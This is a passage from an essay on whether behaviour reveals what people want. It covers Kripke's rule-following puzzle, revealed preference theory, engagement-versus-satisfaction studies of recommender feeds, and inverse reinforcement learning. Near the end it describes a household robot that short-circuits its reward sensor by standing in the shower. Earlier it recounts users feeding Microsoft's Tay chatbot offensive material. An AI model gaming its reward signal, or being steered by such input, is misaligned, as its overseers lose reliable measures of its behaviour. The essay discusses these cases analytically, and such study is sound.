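Kripke answers that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without being a different kind of object, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to take in the numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't make her a potential world champion. The dispute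 is serious for a theory of meaning but much less so for a shopping assistant, which will never have to process such numbers.

Mistakes cause more trouble in practice. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is correct. By the same reasoning, the shopper wants margarine on Fridays. Jared Warren proposes counting only what people do in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed rather than drunk or exhausted. This deals with the tired shopper, but not with someone who forgets to carry even when she is clear-headed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also doubtful that anyone could specify conditions that guarantee correct answers without already assuming which function she means.

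Kripke's remaining objection is that a person's disposition determines how she will answer an addition problem, while what she means by "plus" determines how she should answer it. Similarly, if the basket of Anscombe's shopper doesn't match his list, he should change the basket, not the list. Anandi Hattiangadi and others deny that meaning is normative in this sense.

A model can make some use of dispositions if its designers give people new cases and record how those people correct themselves. The woman who forgot to carry, for example, may change her answer after counting out 38 beans. Each new case makes the record longer, but the record is still finite.

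David Lewis thought the answer lay in the functions themselves. Adding is a way of going on as before when the numbers get large, and nothing about the woman marks 57 as the place to do something different. Quus is less natural than plus ("worse by a disjunction", in Lewis's phrase), so it is a less eligible thing for anyone to mean. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object to a similar proposal based on simplicity, since people know what they mean without working out the simplest explanation of their past answers. Their objection is a problem for an account of how the woman knows what she means, but a model observing her has to work out an explanation of her answers anyway.

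Naturalness is therefore the easiest of these replies to build into a model. Every learning method favours some rules over others, and its designers can make it favour short ones. A program for quus usually needs an extra condition that a program for plus does not. But which program is shorter depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a basic word for quus and none for plus, plus would need the extra condition. People also have intentions with real exceptions. For example, another shopper might buy margarine every Friday because that is when he bakes.

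Barman and colleagues show how much a model's design can change how it handles cases beyond its training examples. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with numbers of up to twenty digits. It got 76% of new sums of that size right, but none with one or two more digits. When the researchers changed the design to mark each digit's column, without telling the model how to carry, accuracy rose to 73% at one or two extra digits and was 34% at three or four. They concede that the test does not separate the ability to add from the ability to represent long numbers. It also provides little evidence about much larger models or those that can use a calculator.

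Kripke's own solution relies on other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can say that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours in enough cases. Similarly, a grocer would object if a customer answered 5 to 68 + 57. But a community has done only finitely many sums too, so the sceptic can ask which rule the community is following.

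A model can learn from a community's corrections. Barman and colleagues point out that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a benchmark is a fixed set of past judgements. Developers can narrow this difference by continually collecting users' corrections and retraining the model on them. But a community can settle only part of what a helper needs to know. It can decide that "butter" does not cover margarine, but not which of the two a particular shopper wanted.

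### Two shoppers who behave alike

The mentalist thinks this leaves out what goes on inside the shopper. Two shoppers might behave alike in every possible situation, even though one has decided to buy butter and the other is a machine that looks up its next movement in an enormous table. The mentalist says that only the first intends anything. Jerry Fodor defended a similar view, that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in an inner language.

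Dennett replies that very different processes can produce the same pattern. He made a second set of dot pictures that began as blurry clusters. A program repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. Sharp black and white bars gradually appeared, although the program had no instruction to draw them. Someone who looked closely could tell these pictures from the first set, but could still reasonably describe both as bars. Dennett also cites Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside.

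These examples make it plausible that people can share an intention without sharing a mechanism. They do not show that any mechanism would be enough for an intention, and someone could accept all the examples and still think that the machine with the table intends nothing. Dennett says he aims less to prove his view than to show that it may well be right.

Nobody observes a person or machine in every possible situation, so what happens inside them can be useful evidence even for someone who agrees with Dennett. Barman and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a step-by-step procedure for addition. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those. Someone who saw only the answers might have thought it was following the procedure. With 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39%.

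Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two imagined interpreters who try to work out what a person believes and wants. Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about the person. Chalmers reports that approaches based on behaviour alone have gradually fallen out of favour. Researchers can inspect nearly everything inside an AI system, but nobody has such access to a human brain, so a model that studies shoppers has to rely on behaviour, as Davidson's interpreter does.

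The mentalist also has to answer Kripke's sceptic, who is free to look inside the woman's head. A picture or a sentence found there could stand for quus as easily as for plus. Some philosophers reply that meaning plus is a basic fact about her that needs no further explanation. Kripke thought this reply was desperate.

### What each view would count as success

| View | A model has captured an intention if | It has failed if |
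|---|---|---|
| Dennett | attributing the intention predicts what the person does, and does so compactly | defending the attribution takes ever more far-fetched excuses |
| Davidson | the attribution fits an interpretation on which the person is largely rational and right | the person comes out mostly confused |
| Armstrong | it separates wants from lapses as human interpreters would | it predicts perfectly but treats every lapse as a want |
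| Kripke's community | its attributions agree with other people's in enough cases | its answers are bizarre by their standards |
| Mentalist | its output matches a state inside the person | it matches only the behaviour |

The grocer would be wrong on every one of these views if he took his model's forecast of margarine on Fridays to be what the shopper wants. If another model output "butter" and also predicted that the shopper would go back and change the tub, that would be good evidence, on the first four views, that it had captured the shopper's intention. The mentalist would still ask whether the output matched what was in the shopper's head, but in practice would have to judge this from the same list and tubs and whatever the shopper said when asked.

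## What choices show about what people want

Many economists have held that a shopper's grocery receipts are enough to show what the shopper prefers. Paul Samuelson proposed this idea in 1938. Economists at the time explained demand by assuming that people maximise utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of demand from purchases alone.

### Samuelson's test of consistency

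In Samuelson's terms, a shopper who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B reveals a preference for A. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the shopper must never buy B when they could afford A.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on butter and bread:

| Week | Price of butter | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
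|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | A: 4 butter, 2 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £1 | £2 | B: 2 butter, 4 loaves | £10 | £8 |

In each week the shopper could have bought the other week's basket and kept £2. Their purchases therefore reveal a preference for A over B and for B over A, which breaks the axiom. If they had bought six tubs of butter and two loaves in the second week, there would have been no conflict, because that basket would have cost £14 at the first week's prices.

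In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind, even through a chain of several baskets, then some utility function exists that every purchase maximises within the shopper's budget. An economist can calculate such a function from the receipts, but it may not represent what the shopper wants. The late-night viewer could satisfy the usual axioms, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that people who consistently sought their own pain could too.

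Failing the test is hard to interpret too. The shopper may be muddled, or a doctor may have told them after the first week to eat less butter. The axiom assumes that preferences stay the same, but people can rationally change their minds.

Some economists define preference as choice. By their definition, "the viewer prefers to stay up" means only that the viewer stays up when they could go to bed, whatever they say or feel. Others treat preference as a state of mind and choice as evidence of it. Because evidence can mislead, they can say that the viewer stays up but would rather be asleep. A video service that wants to please its viewers has to treat clicks as evidence. If "prefers" only means "clicks on", knowing what viewers prefer gives the service no reason to think they are glad they clicked.

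### What a choice leaves open

Hausman takes an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Someone watching the door would record the same choice twice. Like Davidson's interpreter, the observer can't tell what Tony prefers without knowing what he believes. Similarly, a viewer who doesn't realise that a video service has the film they want will pick something else, and the service's log will show only what they picked.

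People also have preferences among outcomes they cannot choose. A voter marks a ballot because of a preference about who wins, which no single voter decides. In a game where one player moves first, that player has to consider which of the second player's possible replies they would prefer, although they can't choose the reply. Hausman argues that a theory limited to preferences among things a person can choose could not describe such a game. Similarly, a viewer may wish their friends posted less about politics, but they can't express this by clicking on a video.

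Hausman adds that defining preference as choice would make explanations of choices empty. If someone asked why David chose the soup, the answer would always be that he preferred it, which would mean only that he chose it.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that economists use "preference" to mean both what people choose and what makes them better off. These can differ when people act from what Sen called commitment, choosing something they believe is worse for them than an available alternative. For example, someone might sit through a friend's dull two-hour film because they promised to. A service that measures enjoyment by watching time would wrongly count this as two hours of enjoyment.

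Hausman disagrees with Sen about how to use the word "preference". He uses it for a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including their promises, so he would say that the loyal friend does prefer to watch the film. But he agrees that we can't tell from this preference whether the film did them any good. In one of his examples, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate, although she rightly believes that the result won't affect her interests.

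### Thoma's defence and Hausman's reply

In 2021, the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended a version of revealed preference theory in which saying that someone prefers one option to another means only that they do or would choose it. She deals with Tony by describing the options as he saw them. Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony chose it believing that he couldn't. They made different choices, so their preferences differ too.

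Thoma also argues that everyday preferences are too coarse for decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice. She might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Decision theory assumes that preferences hold in every context, so the options people rank have to be as specific as "tea on the morning of an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards options this specific. If preferences are just choices, economists don't need people to have such attitudes, and don't have to explain the psychology behind the choices.

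Hausman replies that descriptions of choices are no more detailed than descriptions of attitudes. An economist who had recorded Thoma's drinks for months would still be surprised when she had tea on a calm morning because of a sore throat. Treating preferences as the same in every context is a simplification on either view. He also objects that Tony's behaviour doesn't show which options he thought he had. An observer must first find out what Tony believes, which requires assumptions about what he wants. Even if Tony says "I believe Vesuvio is closed", his words are evidence of his belief only if he wants to tell the truth. Hausman grants that Thoma could leave the study of beliefs to somebody else.

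Hausman's main objection concerns the words "do or would". He says he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferences required actual choices, it would follow that he has no preference between them, and it plainly doesn't. If it is enough that he *would* choose the toast, the economist is saying that he now has a disposition to choose it if he comes to believe that he faces the choice. Hausman thinks this disposition is itself a mental preference. He concedes that his account covers only human preferences. Guala has persuaded him that committees, animals and robots can also have dispositions that depend on beliefs.

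Even if Thoma is right, a click log is not enough to show what people want, because her version requires knowing which options people thought they had and what they would choose in situations nobody has observed. A service may have a record of what it put on the screen, but not of what the viewer noticed or expected to find further down. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out from behaviour how much an agent values different outcomes, has a mathematical version of the same problem.

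### How longer sessions can mean less satisfaction

A service might know exactly what its users believe and still misread them because they have conflicting desires. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a service to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips for a guest who may be hoping the host will take it away. Their model assumes that an online platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading them.

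Each user in the model has an impulsive part and a reflective part. The reflective part gets an average value v from each item it still wants to see, and each item costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item it wants another with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive part simply reacts. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once the reflective part has had enough, the user sees another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The expected length of a session, T, and the expected satisfaction of the reflective part, S, are therefore

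T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part can foresee all this. If S would be negative, the user never opens the app.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective part wants five videos and gains 1 from each. The results then depend on how moreish the videos are:

| Moreishness p | Videos watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
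| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can see only how much the user watches. As it makes its videos more "moreish", or harder to stop watching, viewing doubles, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no satisfaction.

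Now suppose the platform makes its videos more absorbing for the reflective part, so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0. The user again watches ten videos on average, but their satisfaction is now 10. A platform that knew only the session length could not tell this user from the one who got nothing out of it.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since a gripping series may also be a good one. Suppose that v starts at 2 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p. Satisfaction then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, after which it falls, reaching zero when the user is watching about fourteen videos. More viewing therefore indicates greater satisfaction only up to six videos, and less satisfaction after that.

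The model assumes that the reflective part's preferences are the user's real ones, though someone could object that an impulsive evening may be worth having. It also assumes that users foresee how a visit will go, but people who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off.

Real platforms can also check whether people come back over the following months, not just how long each session lasted. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how companies test changes to their products, cites a finding that signs of content quality are associated with lower predicted engagement but can increase long-term retention. It also reports that a change to a social media ranking can take around a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. A company that tested for a week could see the extra viewing but miss most of the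 people who later left.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Kleinberg and colleagues show that use and satisfaction could diverge, but not that they do. To find out, researchers have to ask people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, covering the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to see others like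 it.

Participants valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations). Its tweets overall expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Yet Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

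Over all tweets, users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the most recent tweets, so these results don't show that engagement is a poor guide to what people want in general. The gain was 0.06, though, which is small for a system with so much data. The algorithm clearly failed on political tweets, where people reply to and linger over things they would rather not see.

The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users at large. Because it captured a single moment, the audit also could not show how a feed affects people over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave users of X, as Twitter is now called, either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative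 direction. If a feed can change opinions, it has partly caused some of the choices recorded in its log.

### Feeds that ask people what they want

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems will have to ask users about their second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. For instance, someone who clicks on celebrity gossip may wish that it didn't tempt them. The paper claims that nobody can infer such preferences from behavioural data. This is too strong, because people can reveal them by installing website blockers, deleting apps or leaving their phones in the kitchen. But a platform's log rarely includes such acts, so asking may still be the practical option.

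Several companies now ask users about the videos they recommend, and some report that using the answers increases satisfaction and engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day randomised test on a short-video platform. Adding questionnaire answers to the ranking increased both reported satisfaction and watch time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model built on surveys of users' "true interest" and reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, the match between Meta's recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%.

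In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these platforms found changes that increased both use and satisfaction. But a company has little reason to adopt or publicise a change that makes users happier if it also reduces viewing time. Published successes are therefore weak evidence of how often use and satisfaction conflict.

Instagram lets users read the interests it has inferred from their behaviour, delete the wrong ones and add their own. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report in *CLEAR* that 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. This is good evidence that behaviour can reveal people's interests, at least at the level of topics such as painting. But when users rejected an interest, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that they had viewed such content without being personally interested in it.

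Guo and colleagues then compared recommended videos that matched an interest the user had declared with other videos recommended to the same group. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video, and the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher. An algorithm would therefore promote the matching videos if it ranked by likes but demote them if it ranked by watching time. The reason for these differences is unclear because the comparison was not randomised. People may have declared interests they wished they had, or Instagram may have been bad at choosing videos on a topic new to it.

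Asking users what they want also helps little unless the system acts on their answers. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a test lasting several months in which users could tap short suggested phrases to show what they wanted from a feed. The phrases attracted more taps, but they did not significantly improve the feed until the system also reranked it according to the answers.

### What a click was for

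Richard Harper and Dave Randall, who study how people use computers at work and in everyday life, argue that treating acts as things software can count, such as clicks, likes and watching times, leaves out what the person was trying to do. Before engineers can train a model, they have to sort acts into types that apply to every user, such as "opened the page". Suppose three people open a shop's page for a pram. One is expecting a baby, another works for a rival shop and is checking the price, and the third wants to settle an argument about what prams cost. The log contains three identical events. Harper and Randall say that such a model reduces people with purposes to users who merely act.

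Harper and Randall draw on Wittgenstein's view that an act gets its meaning from the practices and circumstances around it. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after sixteen hours because it had begun to make racist and sexist remarks. Tay learned from what people said to it, and Harper and Randall think that many users understood this and fed it offensive material to make it look foolish. Tay's makers had a complete record of what these users typed, but anyone who treated it as a sample of ordinary conversation would misunderstand why they typed it.

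Experimental evidence suggests that people also act with an algorithm in mind in less dramatic cases. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gave participants different descriptions of how a recommender learned their preferences, without changing the recommender, and their behaviour changed considerably. If a listener skips a song they enjoy so that the system won't recommend similar ones for a week, a model that treats the skip as dislike is wrong about their taste.

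Harper and Randall still think machine learning is useful, because a good enough fit works well for translation and many other tasks. They also deny that purposes are hidden inside people's heads, since people make their purposes clear to one another through what they do together. But if purposes are public, a fuller record of what people do could reveal them. The expectant parent has probably also searched for cots, and the rival's employee has probably opened forty other product pages that morning. Zhao and colleagues' system had such a record, and inferred people's motives from days of their computer use.

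Harper and Randall would answer that context is too large and too vague for a computer to take in. They based this on systems up to GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, and later models can take in far more. Their objection about the three identical pram events applies however good the model is, because no model can recover a difference that is missing from the log.

### When people's answers mislead

A defender of behavioural data can reply that people give up almost nothing by telling a survey that they want more documentaries, but give up two hours by watching something else. People answering the survey may also be flattering themselves, may not know what they want, or may say what they think the researcher would approve of.

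There is good evidence that people don't fully know what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a social media feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The others received written instructions to consider the same things and described their feed again. The researchers built a feed from each description, using stored posts from the social network Bluesky, and showed each participant their two feeds side by side. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. The group with written instructions was split almost evenly. People had asked for something like "unbiased news" without considering whether they wanted foreign stories or how alarming the tone should be. Their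 first descriptions were sincere but incomplete, so a platform that followed them exactly would often have disappointed them.

Social pressure is harder to measure. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to create a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds were more reliable than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. But people may choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately left out people who didn't have one.

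People can also sincerely want things that are bad for public life. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets by what the participant said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only those few tweets to choose from, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. Agan and colleagues had earlier found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may want to hear from their own political side even after thinking about it, but favour their own race more by reflex.

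Survey answers need interpreting just as clicks do, but the two tend to mislead for different reasons. What people click on late at night can be distorted by tiredness and habit, and what they tell a researcher by the wish to look good. When clicks and answers agree, they are therefore better evidence of what people want than either alone, but when they disagree, somebody has to decide which to trust.

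People's choices can move closer to their stated preferences when those preferences are easy to act on. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple screen prompted users to choose which news pages to follow. The pages they followed became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences, and the reduction in partisan slant lasted. The intervention also affected the news they read outside Facebook. If users had stated those preferences only to look good, they would probably have ignored the prompt or soon gone back to their old pages. At least part of the gap between what these users said and did came from never having got round to changing their settings.

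## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not settle what a person wants

A video service's log leaves out a lot, but even a complete record of its viewers' behaviour would not settle what they want. Computer scientists have worked out how much such a record would leave open. Their work began because people often can't tell a machine exactly what they want it to achieve.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

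In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that designers assign to each situation and action. In chess they can assign 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it is hard to know which numbers would get a robot to scramble an egg. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone who already does the task well and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour.

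A robot that only copies an expert has no guidance in situations the expert never faced, but with a reward function it can work out which action would earn the most reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Economists use nearly the same method under another name. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data could hardly show what a tax cut would do. A group of economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off and reduce emissions.

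Ng and Russell assumed that the person chooses perfectly, and considered their policy, a complete rule for what they do in every situation. A policy is optimal for a reward function if, in every situation, no other action would lead to more total reward. In this total, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step into the future. Every reward function for which the person's policy is optimal is a possible explanation of their behaviour.

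Suppose that at eleven o'clock the late-night viewer can watch another video, which is worth w, or go to bed and have a good morning, which is worth m. Watching rules out the good morning. If the viewer chooses perfectly and watches, then

w ≥ γm

With γ at 0.9, this holds if the video is worth 10 and the morning 5, if the video is worth 1 and the morning 0, or if both are worth 0 because the viewer doesn't care what happens.

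Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities that more observation could remove from those it couldn't. Observation can't rule out that a person is indifferent to every outcome, because an indifferent person might do anything. It also can't fix the scale of the rewards, but this is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same wants as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The remaining ambiguity comes from seeing the person in too few circumstances. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could freely rearrange which actions lead to which results could remove it with a small number of experiments.

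For example, suppose an experimenter can set the probability p that staying up will spoil the morning. If the video is worth w and a good morning is worth m, then, leaving out the discount, watching is worth w + (1 − p)m and going to bed is worth m, so the viewer should watch whenever w ≥ pm. If they watch at every probability up to 40% and go to bed above that, then w = 0.4m, which means a good morning is worth two and a half times as much to them as the video.

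Real people are less consistent than this, so many current methods assume only that people choose the better option more often. In the commonest version,

probability of watching = e^Q(watch) / (e^Q(watch) + e^Q(bed))

where Q is the total value of an option, including its consequences. A viewer who watches on 73% of nights values watching 1 unit more than going to bed. The two values could be 1 and 0, but they could also be 101 and 100, or −100 and −101. The choices therefore don't show whether the viewer is having a pleasant evening or a dreadful one.

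The reason people choose inconsistently is also unsettled. Economists usually attribute it to passing influences that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. Computer scientists often model the person as gaining something from varying their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the two accounts predict exactly the same data.

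### The easy goal inference problem

All these methods rely on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asks how an observer could do without one, even given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical obstacles, but he considers it far from solved.

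The table would show how the viewer would behave in any situation, including when they would stop watching if the phone were in the kitchen and how they would reply to any question about sleep. It would also show whether the man pumping poisoned water would stop on hearing that the poison had lost its strength. But none of the behaviour in the table would be labelled as a mistake.

Christiano thinks this matters most when a machine is meant to do better than the people it learns from. Machine learning researchers usually consider a more accurate model a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a tired radiologist reproduces the radiologist's errors. To improve on the radiologist, a program needs a way to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's errors "the main affair".

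Most existing models of error just add random noise to good choices. Christiano accepts that this is good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where people make complicated, systematic mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly what several standard models of choice leave ambiguous, and likewise concludes that eliminating this ambiguity is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

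Christiano also doubts that a better understanding of the brain would settle the question. If scientists found one thing that the brain tends to maximise, it would most likely be reproductive success, and few people would accept that as what they want.

### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the table alone cannot solve Christiano's problem. They represent a person's behaviour as a policy π, and what the person wants as a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Whatever turns the wants into behaviour is the planner, p. It includes the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if

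p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but its consequence matters. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for swimming the English Channel and 0 for everything else. Combined with a planner that has the viewer watch videos regardless of the reward, it correctly predicts everything the viewer has done and would do in any other circumstances. Even a complete table of the viewer's behaviour is therefore consistent with the claim that the viewer wants only to swim the Channel.

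Some other explanations are less silly. At half past eleven the tired viewer can either watch another video or go to bed:

| How the viewer chooses | Reward for watching | Reward for bed | Predicted act | Advice to a helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Watches | Queue up the next video |
| Takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Watches | Stop the videos |
| Ignores the rewards and watches | 0 | 0 | Watches | Do nothing, as neither option is better |
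| Takes the higher reward when fresh, but watches when tired | 0 | 1 | Watches | Help the viewer get to bed |

The viewer's friends would choose the explanation that mentions tiredness. Armstrong and Mindermann call the others "degenerate" and show how to build them for any policy. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to every alternative, so that the person is perfectly rational. Another reverses both the rewards and the planner, so that the person always does the worst thing possible. A third gives everything a reward of 0.

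More experiments would not help, because the policy already includes the result of every possible experiment. When the experimenter varied the risk of a bad morning, the results suggested that a good morning was worth two and a half videos. But suppose the viewer always picks the worse option, and that a video is worth −1 to them and a good morning −2.5. They would make the same choices, watching up to a risk of 40% and going to bed above it.

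Statistical inference also needs the missing assumption. To judge how well a reward function explains some behaviour, a statistician has to consider every planner that might have produced it and weight each by its prior plausibility. The behaviour doesn't supply those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be purely from what is.

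If asked, the viewer will say that they would rather be asleep, but using that statement as evidence requires an assumption about when people tell the truth and know their own minds. Armstrong gave this answer to a commenter who pointed out that people often describe their own failures of rationality, and it is much like Hausman's point about Tony and the restaurant. The assumption may be entirely sensible, but the observer has to supply it, because the table would contain the same words if the viewer's reward were for doing whatever they do.

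Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether looking inside the person would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She holds a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that pair. Both wants lead her to call, although in this hand they are exact opposites.

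If Alice were a program, someone could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would settle the matter only if the parts of the code labelled "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" really stood for those things. With a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what her brain states stand for.

An earlier, informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine whose entire program is public. The machine keeps pressing one button, but if an observer presses a switch, it starts pressing a second one instead. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like forced brain surgery. It might want to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

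One reader asked why we shouldn't conclude that the machine wants nothing. A retractable pen also changes its behaviour when someone presses a button, and nobody attributes values to it. The objection is fair for the machine, but the reply was that many human values also shift for reasons that may or may not matter. For example, when a viewer stops watching because autoplay is off, it is often unclear whether the new setting freed them or merely got in their way.

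### What a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, without knowing what someone wants, a helper has no safe course of action. They base this on a result about regret. A policy's regret is the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the policy itself earns.

Suppose that on each of ten nights a helper can either queue up videos or switch off the app. The viewer wants either ten late nights or ten early ones, and each night that goes as they want is worth 1. If the helper queues up videos on k nights, it scores k if the viewer wants late nights and 10 − k if they want early ones. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score of 10, is therefore either 10 − k or k. One of these must be at least 5, so every policy risks at least half the maximum regret of 10.

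Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies robots with unreliable reward sensors. In their example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, the robot can't determine whether the false readings are those from the shower or those from baking cakes. The proof pairs every reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. Whatever the robot does, its rewards under the two add up to the same total, so it can do well on one only by doing badly on the other.

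In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is more than this theorem shows. A helper that queues up videos on exactly five nights has a regret of 5 either way, which is half the maximum. The bound also treats every reward function as possible, including the one about swimming the Channel. It gives the worst case for a helper that can rule nothing out, not the likely outcome. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising for the same reason, and take it as an incentive to state precisely which faults a robot should expect.

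### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

When too many explanations fit the data, as with quus, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the razor would leave the wrong explanations, although one might expect it to remove the Channel-swimming one, which looks needlessly elaborate, and leave the sensible one.

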